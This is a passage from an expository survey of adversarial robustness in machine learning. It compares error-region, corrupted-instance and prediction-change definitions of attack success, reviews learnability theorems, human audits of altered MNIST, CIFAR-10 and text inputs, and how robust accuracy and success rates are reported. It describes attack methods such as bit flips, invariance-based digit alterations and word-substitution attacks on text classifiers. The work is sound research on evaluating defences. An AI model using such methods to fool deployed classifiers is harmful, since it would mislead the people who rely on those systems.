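The gap comes from the training sample. A random input satisfies a 20-bit conjunction with a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, so 7,232 examples almost never include a "yes". FIND-S then removes no bits and returns the conjunction of all 100. This model answers "no" to every input except the string of 100 ones, so it behaves almost exactly like the constant classifier. It is nearly always right because the correct answer is nearly always "no". For rules of 14 to 99 bits, the average ordinary error was below one in 10,000.

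A random input has about 50 zeros, and the attacker has to flip all of them before the model answers "yes". The result is the string of 100 ones, which also satisfies the correct rule, so the model classifies it correctly. Yet this is the nearest successful attack under prediction change and corrupted instance. An attacker who wants an error can instead flip only the zeros among the rule's 20 bits, of which there are about 10. The correct answer then becomes "yes" while the model still answers "no".

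The difference is larger for risk at a fixed budget. With ten flips, an attacker can satisfy the 20-bit rule whenever at most ten of its bits are 0, which is true of about 59% of inputs. The error-region risk of the 100-bit model is therefore about 0.59. Its corrupted-instance risk at the same budget is about one in a million, and its prediction-change risk is far smaller. An evaluator using either of the last two measures would report that attacks on the model almost never succeed.

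These figures also fit the agreement conditions. Initial correctness holds for all but about one input in a million, so prediction change and corrupted instance give almost the same results. Truth proximity fails badly, because ten flips can change the correct label of more than half of the inputs. The error-region measure therefore gives different results from the other two.

The second algorithm, the Swapping Algorithm, comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolvability, which models evolution as a form of learning. It keeps one conjunction at a time and considers neighbours that add a bit, drop a bit or swap one bit for another. It scores them on random examples and moves to one that does better or, if none does, to one that does about equally well. With the same target of 1% error, it considers conjunctions of at most eight bits. If the correct rule has eight bits or fewer, the algorithm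 finds it exactly. Otherwise, it settles on an eight-bit conjunction that is right at least 99% of the time.

For correct rules of 20 to 99 bits, the three measures gave nearly the same values for the models this algorithm produced. An eight-bit conjunction has a prediction-change robustness of 8/2 + 2⁻⁸, or about 4.0. When an attacker makes such a model answer "yes", the longer correct rule almost certainly still gives "no", so the changed prediction is also an error. Prediction change consistently gave slightly higher values than the other two, for the reason shown at input 10 in the two-bit example.

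The choice of measure therefore affects how the algorithms compare. On a 20-bit rule, the FIND-S model looks more than twelve times as robust as the Swapping Algorithm's when measured by prediction change (50 flips against 4), but only about two and a half times as robust when measured by error region (10 against 4). FIND-S is still ahead, but most of its apparent advantage came from its model rarely answering "yes".

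Uniformly random bits are very different from photographs, as Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge for theoretical results of this kind generally. The experiment shows that the definitions can diverge by a factor of five on an ordinary learning problem, but does not estimate how often they diverge on images.

### A perfect model

Suppose the model has learned the correct rule exactly, so h = c. Then the attacker can never produce an error, so the error-region risk is zero at every budget and the error-region robustness is infinite. The model is still vulnerable by the other two measures, which coincide because it is right on every original input. For the three-bit classifier of the previous section, both give a robustness of 1.625 flips, as before.

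An infinite value for a perfect model seems right, but it makes averaging awkward. In the experiment, FIND-S identified the correct rule when that rule had one to eight bits, or all 100, and Diochnos and colleagues had to leave those lengths off their error-region plot. A tiny change in the error rate can also make the measure infinite. The 100-bit model that errs on one input in a million has an error-region robustness of about 10, but a model with no errors has an infinite one. This happens because error-region robustness measures how close a typical input is to some error, and even a tiny set of errors can be close to almost every input.

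This is normal in high dimensions. For uniformly random strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that an attacker facing any model with an ordinary error of 1% can raise the error-region risk to 50% with about 1.17√n bit flips and to 99% with about 2.34√n. For 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum amount a set of a given size must grow when all points within a given distance are added to it. If the model misclassifies 1% of the strings, at least half of all strings are within about 117 flips of a misclassified one, whatever the shape of the misclassified set.

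Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to many other distributions and give a version for prediction change. The error-region theorem applies only to a model that is sometimes wrong, while the prediction-change theorem applies to any model, even a perfect one, that does not give nearly all inputs the same label.

### A correct rule that fails its own test

Gourdeau and colleagues found a more extreme conflict between correctness and corrupted-instance robustness. A parity function answers 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is odd and 0 if it is even. Flipping any of those bits changes the answer, so every input is one flip away from an input with the other label. A model that computes the parity function exactly never makes a mistake, but its corrupted-instance risk is 1 at any budget of one flip or more, which means an attacker succeeds on every input.

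A model that always answers 0 does better than the correct rule. On uniformly random inputs it is wrong about half of the originals, and since its answer never changes, its corrupted-instance risk stays at 1/2. A learning algorithm that minimised this risk would choose a constant rule over the correct one. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, proves the same for every monotone conjunction when the attacker can flip one bit. With three bits, the correct rule has a risk of 4/8, because an attacker succeeds on 111 and on the three patterns with a single 0. Always answering "no" has a risk of 1/8, because it fails only on 111.

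As the attack budget grows, the corrupted-instance criterion pushes every model toward giving the same answer for all inputs. Once the budget covers the whole input space, only a constant model can keep its answers from changing. Under the error-region criterion with the same budget, a model must instead classify every input correctly.

One could blame the budget for this instead of the criterion. If the aim is to allow only changes that preserve the class, no positive budget is small enough for a parity function, because every single flip changes the class. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) develops a response along these lines. It constructs cases in which the best classifiers for a robust loss and for ordinary error differ drastically, and proposes a requirement that adapts to how far apart the classes are in the data. Where two classes are close together, the model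 has to be stable only over a short distance. This keeps the corrupted-instance idea and removes the absurd cases, but someone has to know or estimate the distances between the classes.

### How much data the error region demands

Gourdeau and colleagues study whether a learner can meet the error-region criterion. They start from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner receives random labelled examples and must, with high probability, return a model with a low error rate. They replace the ordinary error rate with the error-region risk. A class of rules counts as efficiently learnable if the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of bits and the required accuracy and confidence.

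Their first theorem is that, if the examples may come from any distribution, a learner can efficiently learn only trivial classes of rules against an attacker who flips a single bit. A trivial class has at most two rules, which disagree on every input.

A small example shows the idea of the proof. In the data, the first two bits are always equal, and the correct label is either the first bit or the second. No number of training examples can show which, and ordinary error is zero either way. But when the attacker flips one of the two bits, the two candidate rules disagree, so any prediction the model makes is wrong under one of them. The model's risks under the two rules therefore add up to at least 1, so the risk is at least 1/2 under at least one rule.

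This may not count against the learner, because the altered inputs never occur in the data. If a second bit always duplicates the first, an input in which they differ may be meaningless, and Gourdeau grants that it might be unfair to require good performance there. The later results therefore cover only log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a fixed factor. Uniformly random bits are the simplest case. The restriction rules out perfect duplicates but allows moderate correlation between bits.

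The corrupted-instance criterion is easier to satisfy in this respect. Gourdeau contrasts the theorem with earlier work by Montasser and colleagues, who proved learning guarantees for this criterion that hold for any distribution. Their method adds every altered version of each training example to the training set, with the original's label. This does not work under the error-region criterion, because an altered version may have a different correct label.

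Restricting the distribution helps only against weak attackers. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that no learner can efficiently learn monotone conjunctions on uniformly random inputs if the attacker's budget grows faster than log n, where n is the number of bits. Efficient learning is possible under any log-Lipschitz distribution, including the uniform one, if the budget grows no faster than log n.

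The 20-bit rules of the FIND-S experiment illustrate the negative half. If two 20-bit conjunctions share no bits and one of them is correct, a sample of about 363,000 random examples has an even chance of containing no input that satisfies either. A learner who sees only "no" labels cannot tell which rule is correct. But by flipping ten bits, an attacker can satisfy one rule and not the other on more than half of the inputs. Whatever model that learner chooses, its error-region risk is above a quarter for at least one of the two rules.

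In the positive half, if the correct rule has only about log n bits, "yes" examples are common enough for the learner to identify it exactly. If the rule is much longer, an attacker who can flip log n bits can rarely satisfy it, so a model that misses the rule does little harm.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) turned the negative result into an explicit bound on the number of examples needed, which is exponential in the number of bits the attacker can flip. Gourdeau states that, for large enough problems, the bound grows almost as fast as 4^ρ, where ρ is the number of flips. The paper also extends the positive result to decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test a fixed number of bits.

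All these results assume that the learner only receives random examples. Monotone conjunctions become easy to learn if the learner can ask for the correct label of any input. It starts from the string of all ones, which every monotone conjunction accepts, and sets one bit at a time to 0. Each bit that changes the answer to "no" belongs to the rule. The learner can therefore identify any rule on 100 bits exactly with 100 questions, and a model that equals the correct rule has no error region.

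The hard part is therefore obtaining labels for inputs that random data does not supply. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) proves that asking for the labels of inputs close to the training examples does not remove this difficulty, even though the attacker's altered inputs are also close to the originals. Learning conjunctions on uniformly random inputs still takes at least 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) such queries when the attacker can flip ρ bits. If every nearby input has the label "no", asking about more of them reveals very little.

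Gourdeau also considers a stronger kind of help, in which the learner shows its current model to an oracle. The oracle either confirms that the model is correct everywhere within some distance of a training example or returns an input on which the model is wrong. If that distance equals the attacker's budget, learning becomes possible for any distribution, though the number of questions needed depends on the class of rules. If the distance is any smaller, learning from any distribution is impossible for a wide variety of classes. Assuming such an oracle exists comes close to assuming that someone can already evaluate the error-region criterion.

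### The reasons for preferring it

Diochnos and colleagues advocate the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a misclassification in every setting. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues preferred it for a similar reason, arguing that an attacker's power should come from making the model and the correct rule differ. An attack that changes the model's prediction and the correct label together, as at input 01 in the two-bit example, exposes no fault in the model.

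Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues were more cautious in the extended journal version of *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2021). They said they chose the error-region risk because most papers had studied the corrupted-instance risk, which left the error-region risk less well understood. They added that the corrupted-instance criterion needs classes that are well separated, or rules that are stable under small changes, while the error region is more relevant when many inputs lie close to the boundary between classes. The 2022 paper on decision lists uses the error region for this last reason, and because the correct rule always has the lowest possible error-region risk.

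In her thesis, Gourdeau writes that the choice should depend on the learning problem. Her first example is CIFAR-10, where the classes "boat" and "dog" are so far apart that a small change will not turn one into the other. Her second is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8 and some digits could pass for either a 1 or a 7. Her position seems the most defensible. The parity and conjunction results show that the corrupted-instance criterion can be badly wrong, but only where the perturbation budget is large enough to cross a boundary between classes.

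### The difficulty of measuring it

Wang and colleagues object to the error-region criterion on practical grounds, because the correct labels of the altered inputs are missing. If the inputs are strings of 100 bits and an attacker may flip up to ten, about 19 trillion strings are within reach of each original, and an exhaustive check would need the correct label of every one. For real-valued inputs, Gourdeau and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to compute the risk exactly under either the error-region or the corrupted-instance criterion, because there are infinitely many candidates. Evaluators using the corrupted-instance criterion avoid the exact computation by running attacks, which need only the label of the original.

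Missing labels are less of a problem for checking an attack than for finding one. If someone claims that the model gets an altered photograph wrong, a person can check the claim by labeling that photograph. An evaluator could run an ordinary attack, have people label the altered images it produces, and count only the real errors, which would give a lower bound on the error-region risk. But this would miss every case like input 00 in the two-bit example, where the correct answer changes and the model's answer does not. An attack that searches for a changed or wrong-looking prediction would not stop at such an input, so nobody would label it.

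The criterion also assumes that each input has one correct label. Two doctors may label the same scan differently, and then there is no function c to compare the model with. The corrupted-instance criterion still works, because it needs only a list of inputs and their given labels. The reviewer of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues noticed that when labels are random, a model's risk under attack can be lower than its error rate without one. Suppose each input has a 90% chance of being labelled "yes". The best possible model always answers "yes" and is wrong 10% of the time. If c(x) is defined as the more likely label, this model equals c, so its error-region risk is zero at every budget.

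Diochnos and colleagues handle missing labels by separating the definition of risk from the method of estimating it. An evaluator can define success by the error region and, when the correct label c(x') is unknown, estimate the risk with the corrupted-instance rate. This estimate is off by at most the share of inputs whose correct label can change within the budget. For the 100-bit model and the 20-bit rule, with ten flips allowed, that share is about 59%, and the estimate's actual error is nearly as large.

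## When the perturbation changes the correct answer

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if the perturbations don't change the correct label. When they do, evaluators can overcount or undercount the model's errors, as happens at inputs 00 and 01 in the two-bit example.

The same happens with images. If an attacker stays within the budget but redraws a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, the evaluator counts the correct answer "5" from the model as a successful attack and the wrong answer "3" as a failed one.

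*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an x' whose correct label differs from that of x although the model's prediction is the same for both: h(x') = h(x) but c(x') ≠ c(x). In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) also require that the model classify x correctly, that x' stay within the budget and that people still recognise some class in x'. Without a budget, such examples would be trivial to find, because any ordinary digit that the model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8.

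### A reference that must keep its label

Suggala and colleagues define success relative to a reference classifier g, which for photographs would be human vision. An altered input x' within the budget is adversarial for h if

h(x) = g(x), g(x') = g(x) and h(x') ≠ g(x).

Under this definition, an attack succeeds when the model agrees with the reference on the original input, the reference gives the altered input the same label, and the model gives it a different one. A change from "3" to "5" that matches the reference no longer counts as a success. However, the definition still misses the error when the model wrongly stays at "3", because it excludes every perturbation that changes the reference label.

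The adversarial risk is then the share of inputs that have at least one such x'. Suggala and colleagues study two-class problems and minimise the ordinary error plus λ times this risk, where λ ≥ 0. Their main theorem assumes that g is Bayes-optimal, which means that it gives every input its likelier label and so has the lowest possible ordinary error. Every classifier that minimises the sum is then also Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of λ. This is because g has zero adversarial risk as well as the lowest ordinary error. An adversarial x' must keep g's label but change the classifier's, which is impossible when the classifier is g itself. Any classifier with a higher ordinary error therefore has a higher sum than g, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict under this definition.

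The usual definition does not require g(x') = g(x), so the same conclusion needs a margin condition. A random input must have zero probability of lying within ε of a point that the Bayes-optimal rule labels differently. If no Bayes-optimal rule meets this condition, Suggala and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always leads to a classifier that is not Bayes-optimal, so training for robustness reduces accuracy.

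They illustrate the problem with two points that have opposite labels and lie closer together than ε. Suppose half of all inputs fall on each point. The correct rule makes no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input onto the other point, where the rule gives the other label. A rule that gives both points the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The usual objective is ordinary error plus λ times the increase in error under attack. It equals λ for the correct rule and 0.5 for the constant rule, so minimizing it selects the constant rule when λ exceeds 0.5. With the reference included, the objective is zero for the correct rule, so minimizing it selects that rule at every λ.

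In a simulation, Suggala and colleagues drew 100,000 points from two squares that lie two units apart and trained linear classifiers on them. In each square, 30% of the labels contradicted the majority, so no classifier could have an error below 30%. The trained classifiers had an error of 30% at every budget up to 1, half the distance between the squares. At larger budgets, their error rose if λ was large.

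### How much of the conflict remains

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues concluded in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a model may have to give up some accuracy to become robust, even with unlimited data. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is a random number whose average is η times the label, where η is small. One of these features alone is nearly useless, but a model that averages them all is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can change the average of each weak feature to −η times the label, so that they all favour the wrong label.

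A model with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of the 5% of inputs whose first feature is misleading, so it must usually follow the weak features when they contradict the first. The attacker takes an input whose first feature is correct and reverses the weak features. The result looks exactly like a member of the other class with a misleading first feature, so the model gives it the other label at least four times in five. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. For a model with 96% accuracy, the limit is 76%. A model that uses only the first feature has standard and robust accuracy of 95%.

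Whether the attacker has changed the correct answer here depends on the reference. The weak features together carry more evidence than the first one, so a Bayes-optimal rule usually changes its label after the attack. Most of these attacks would therefore not count under the definition of Suggala and colleagues. They do count if the reference is a person who looks only at the first feature, because that person's label stays the same. Suggala and colleagues accept that a trade-off returns when the reference is not Bayes-optimal, but they think it is reasonable to assume optimality where people supplied the labels. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by relying on brittle features that people ignore. If that is right, human vision is not Bayes-optimal, as the theorem requires, and the trade-off does not result only from the definition.

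Under the usual definition, overlapping classes can be enough to make accuracy and robustness conflict. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the most robust classifiers for Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes. When two classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, but when one is more common, no classifier is best at both, however much data or computing power is available.

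For example, let the classes be centred on +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and let 90% of inputs belong to the class at +1. The most accurate rule assigns every input above −1.10 to that class and misclassifies 7.0% of inputs. Against an attacker who can move an input by 0.5, the best cut-off is −2.20. It lowers the error under attack from 12.2% to 9.9% but raises the ordinary error to 8.9%, and the additional ordinary errors all fall on the rarer class. If the Bayes-optimal rule is the reference, the cut-off at −1.10 already has zero adversarial risk, and moving it would only reduce accuracy. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves a more general bound for the usual definition, showing that robustness reduces accuracy whenever every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply over short distances.

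Limited models and limited data can leave a classifier vulnerable under either definition. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose error is within two percentage points of the minimum but which puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features. Shifting all of those features slightly changes the model's label on at least 95% of inputs, while the reference label stays the same. They also prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can end at such a classifier if the data never vary in the irrelevant dimensions, because training then never corrects the random initial weights on those dimensions. The Bayes-optimal rule would be both accurate and robust here, but ordinary training does not necessarily find it.

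If the model is flexible enough, optimizing for robustness under the usual definition changes the decision regions only slightly when the perturbation budget ε is small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the most robust two-class classifier with the Bayes-optimal one. Under mild conditions on the data, the regions that the two classifiers assign to a class differ by a distance of at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. Their finite-data result requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1 and two dimensions, that is between a thousand and a million examples, up to a constant factor. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee would require far more examples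 than anyone could collect.

In practice, robust networks now lose less accuracy on unperturbed images than they used to. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that had 93.8% accuracy and no robustness. Their most robust network reached 52.3% under attack but only 84.7% on unperturbed images, a drop they attributed to the training methods. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 93.7% on unperturbed images and 73.7% under a stronger attack, though the best ordinary models by then scored close to 100%.

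### Digits that change while the prediction stays

A defence can also become robust by ignoring changes that alter the correct answer. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the example of a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the threshold at 0.5. Most small changes do not move a pixel across the threshold, so the classifier is very robust to them. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing the extra strokes in a grey just below 0.5. A person sees a 4, but the black-and-white image is the same as before, so the classifier's prediction does not change.

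Jacobsen and colleagues also built a synthetic case in which neither kind of attack finds every error. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions, and the classifier ignores ten of those dimensions when it measures a point's length. An attacker can shift an outer point's length into the ignored dimensions, so that the classifier labels it as inner. That attack doesn't work on inner points, but the attacker can move them to the outer sphere by adding length in the ignored dimensions, which leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged.

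They then tested real models on MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment. Their attack uses no model. For each of 100 test digits, it slightly rotates, shifts or resizes training images of other digits to find the closest match. It then makes the test digit more like that match, either by changing a few pixels completely (a median of 25 out of 784) or by changing any pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit.

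The table gives the success rates and, for the successful alterations, how often each of two models predicted the digit that people now saw. One model had no defence, and the other, Binary-ABS, was among the most robust MNIST models of the time.

| Alteration | People agree on a new digit | Undefended model agrees with them | Binary-ABS agrees with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels | 55% | 80% | 47% |
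| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

People agreed on a new digit for none of the unaltered images and for 88% of those that one of the researchers altered by hand with a budget of 0.4. Every defended model did worse on the altered digits than the undefended one. Yet Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, because evaluators had counted each unchanged prediction as correct.

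Even a correct certificate gives no protection when a perturbation changes the correct answer, because it concerns the labels of the original images. One model in the study has a certificate guaranteeing that it will still give at least 87% of test images their original, correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically within that budget, including those that people did not relabel, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%.

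The comparison with the undefended model is the weakest part of the evidence. In the earlier paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, that model agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel alterations but on none of those at 0.3, so the comparison showed no gap at 0.3. The table's figures for 0.3 also come from only 21 successful images. A separate test by Tramèr and colleagues still supports the same conclusion, because networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but did not remove it. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) still identified no method that improved robustness to invariance-based examples without reducing robustness to ordinary ones.

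### Audits of altered text

Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so assuming that a perturbation preserves the correct answer is much riskier for text than for images. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that deletes words or replaces them with words a language model predicts from the context. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human judges in a shared evaluation decided that 7% of the team's altered texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The team suspects that the language model often supplied antonyms, which fit the grammar as well as synonyms do.

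These figures are not typical of text attacks. The team had the lowest human scores in its round, all the judged samples came from one fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic changes.

*LBA* (2026) compares several word-level attacks and uses the 2024 language model GPT-4o to check whether an attack worked by changing the meaning. Across five attacks on film reviews, GPT-4o found between 60.6% and 66.2% of the altered texts consistent. For three older attacks on news articles, it found between 75.5% and 82.1% consistent. Part of the shortfall is GPT-4o's own error, since it misclassified 8.5% of the unaltered reviews. It may also be vulnerable to the same manipulations as the model under attack, which makes it a less reliable check than a person. Even on these more favourable figures, a text attack's success rate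 can include a substantial share of texts whose correct label may have changed.

### Whether current budgets are small enough

One response is to set the budget so low that no perturbation can change the correct class. Yang and colleagues argue that common budgets already do this. They found that the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. If all classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at budget ε. CIFAR-10 easily meets this condition, because twice the usual budget of 8/255 is only 0.063. The example from Tsipras and colleagues does not meet it, because its classes overlap.

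MNIST shows why this test is too lenient. At a budget of 0.3, the classes need to be at least 0.6 apart. MNIST meets that requirement, yet people saw a new digit in 21% of the automatic alterations at that budget. The test measures distances between images in the dataset, but the nearest image that a person would label differently is usually not in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the data and not the underlying distribution. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an image can be far from every other class and still lie closer to one of them than to other images of its own class.

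Bartoldson and colleagues tested their best CIFAR-10 model against AutoAttack with the standard budget of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled all 2,629 attacked images. They counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same label as the model, so the attack had probably changed the correct answer to the one the model gave. The others showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, a larger difference than its three-point lead over the previous record.

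The study used only three raters, all from the research team, and they knew what it was about. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides some informal support. It shows attacks within 8/255 that turn a house into a road and the sea into a mountain. When a lecture audience had to choose from a short list of classes, it agreed with the model's new label. Such cases may become more common as models improve, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust models fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

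People can notice a perturbation that does not change the correct class. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered by 8/255, but this result does not show how they would label the image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that lays conspicuous geometric patterns over photographs, and six people still chose the correct class out of ten more than 93% of the time.

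For ImageNet, the standard budget is 4/255, and the evidence is thinner. Yang and colleagues found a separation of 0.180 on a subset of its classes, against the required 0.031, but the MNIST result shows that such a separation is weak evidence. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to label 1,008 generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed. Each model matched people about half the time on the images where it disagreed with another model. The average across the two models had to be one half, because exactly one of two opposite answers to a two-way question matches each person's answer. A better comparison uses 17 robust models that were not used to generate the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The class boundaries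 of robust models thus differ from human ones, but the images are not small alterations of photographs, so the study cannot show how often a change of 4/255 alters the correct label.

No single perturbation budget is likely to suit every image. Tramèr and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch that have the same L2 size. One replaces the goldfinch with a pineapple and the other adds invisible noise, so a budget that allows the noise also allows the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance under which every image is closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class is as hard as solving the classification task.

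Until someone has such a distance, evaluators can lower the budget or have people inspect the altered images. A lower budget makes a perturbation less likely to change the correct label, but the defended model may still keep its prediction when a larger change does alter the correct label. In the MNIST experiments, even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 were worse than the undefended network at recognising the altered digits. If people inspect only the images that the model got wrong, they miss cases like input 00 in the two-bit example. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label only those images, and assumed that people would agree with the model on the other 7,371.

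## From single successes to a reported rate

Running an attack and applying the chosen criterion gives one outcome per test input. To turn these outcomes into a percentage, the evaluator must also decide which inputs to count. The calculations below assume that no perturbation changes the correct label, so a prediction is wrong whenever it differs from y.

### One attack, several percentages

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack within the budget makes it misclassify 300 of those 800. The clean accuracy, a, is 80%. The robust accuracy, r, is 50%, because the model still gets 500 images right.

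The error under attack is 1 − r, or 50%. It includes the 300 images that the model misclassified only after the attack and the 200 that it misclassified from the start. Those 200 count because an attacker can submit them unaltered.

The success rate on clean-correct inputs excludes the 200 images that the model misclassified before the attack. The attack succeeded on 300 of the other 800, or 37.5%. In general, if a is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and r is the share of all inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack, the attack succeeds on a share a − r of all inputs, and its success rate on clean-correct inputs is (a − r)/a.

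The prediction-change rate is between 30% and 50%. The 300 images that became misclassified under attack all changed label, and the 500 that stayed correct did not. Any number of the 200 images that were already wrong may also have changed label. If a is the accuracy before the attack and r is the accuracy under attack, the lower bound is a − r and the upper bound is (a − r) + (1 − a) = 1 − r. Knowing a and r does not narrow the range further, because neither depends on whether one wrong label replaced another.

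If a is clean accuracy, r is robust accuracy and s is the success rate on clean-correct inputs, then r = a(1 − s), so a reader can convert between s and r when a paper also reports clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, state this identity for their own experiments. It holds exactly there because they attack only the images the model classified correctly and count all the others as errors.

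The conversion (a − r)/a gives too low a rate if the evaluator alters every image, uses the accuracy on all altered images as r, and some alterations correct a mistake. In the example, an attack that also corrected 25 of the 200 wrong predictions would leave an accuracy of 52.5% on the altered images, and the conversion would give 34.4% instead of 37.5%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* measured this error for 36 models and 19 attacks, which applied alterations such as masks and noise without access to the model. Compared with a direct count on images classified correctly before alteration, the conversion was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average. The bias had little effect on how the models ranked, and the conversion is useful for collections of altered images whose originals are unavailable.

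### When two models change places

Model A is more accurate than model B, but it also loses more of its correct predictions to the same attack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 49% |
| Error under attack | 46% | 51% |
| Success rate on clean-correct inputs | 40% | 30% |
| Prediction-change rate | 36% to 46% | 21% to 51% |

On 1,000 images, the attack changes 360 of model A's 900 correct predictions and 210 of model B's 700. B looks safer by attack success rate (30% against 40% for A), but A looks safer by robust accuracy (54% against 49% for B). The prediction-change rate could favour either model, depending on how often the attack changes predictions that were already wrong.

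Robust accuracy measures how many inputs the model gets right when an attacker alters all of them. The success rate on clean-correct inputs measures how often an attacker can spoil a correct prediction. The prediction-change rate measures how often an attacker can alter the output, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Robust accuracy is a better guide than success rate for choosing between A and B at this budget. If an attacker reaches only a share q of the inputs, a model's overall accuracy is (1 − q)a + qr. A leads by 20 points when q is 0 and by 5 points when q is 1, so it leads at every value in between. Since s = 1 − r/a, a model with both a higher robust accuracy and a higher success rate against it must also have a higher clean accuracy. So whenever the two measures rank two models differently, the model with the lower success rate against it is less accurate both with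 and without an attack.

*RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, argues that robust accuracy reflects a model's initial performance as much as its intrinsic robustness, so studies of attacks should use the success rate, which does not depend on initial performance. The two measures add up to 100% only for a model with perfect clean accuracy. Both rank attacks on a single model in the same order, because the model's clean accuracy is constant.

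Success rates are less reliable for comparing the robustness of different models than the argument suggests, because each model's rate covers only the images it classifies correctly before the attack. A's set contains at least 200 images that B misclassified, and these are probably harder than average. If A also classifies all 700 of B's correct images correctly, the attack breaks between 160 and 360 of A's predictions on those 700, or 23% to 51%, depending on how many of the other 200 it breaks. A may therefore be more robust than B on the 700 shared images, where B's rate is 30%. An evaluator can find out by counting only images that both models classify correctly, as the ImageNet study of plausible errors did with its seven models.

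Counting only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack also doesn't reveal a constant model. For the model that answers "cat" to everything, the success rate and the prediction-change rate are both 0%, while the robust accuracy is 10%.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. They consider two classes and a score whose sign decides the label. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where a permitted perturbation can change the label. No input belongs to both groups, and every input on which an attacker can obtain a wrong answer belongs to one of them. Therefore

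robust error = natural error + boundary error

or, in terms of the two accuracies, 1 − r = (1 − a) + (a − r). For the first example this is 50% = 20% + 30%. For model A it is 46% = 10% + 36%, and for model B it is 51% = 30% + 21%. B has the smaller boundary error and the larger total.

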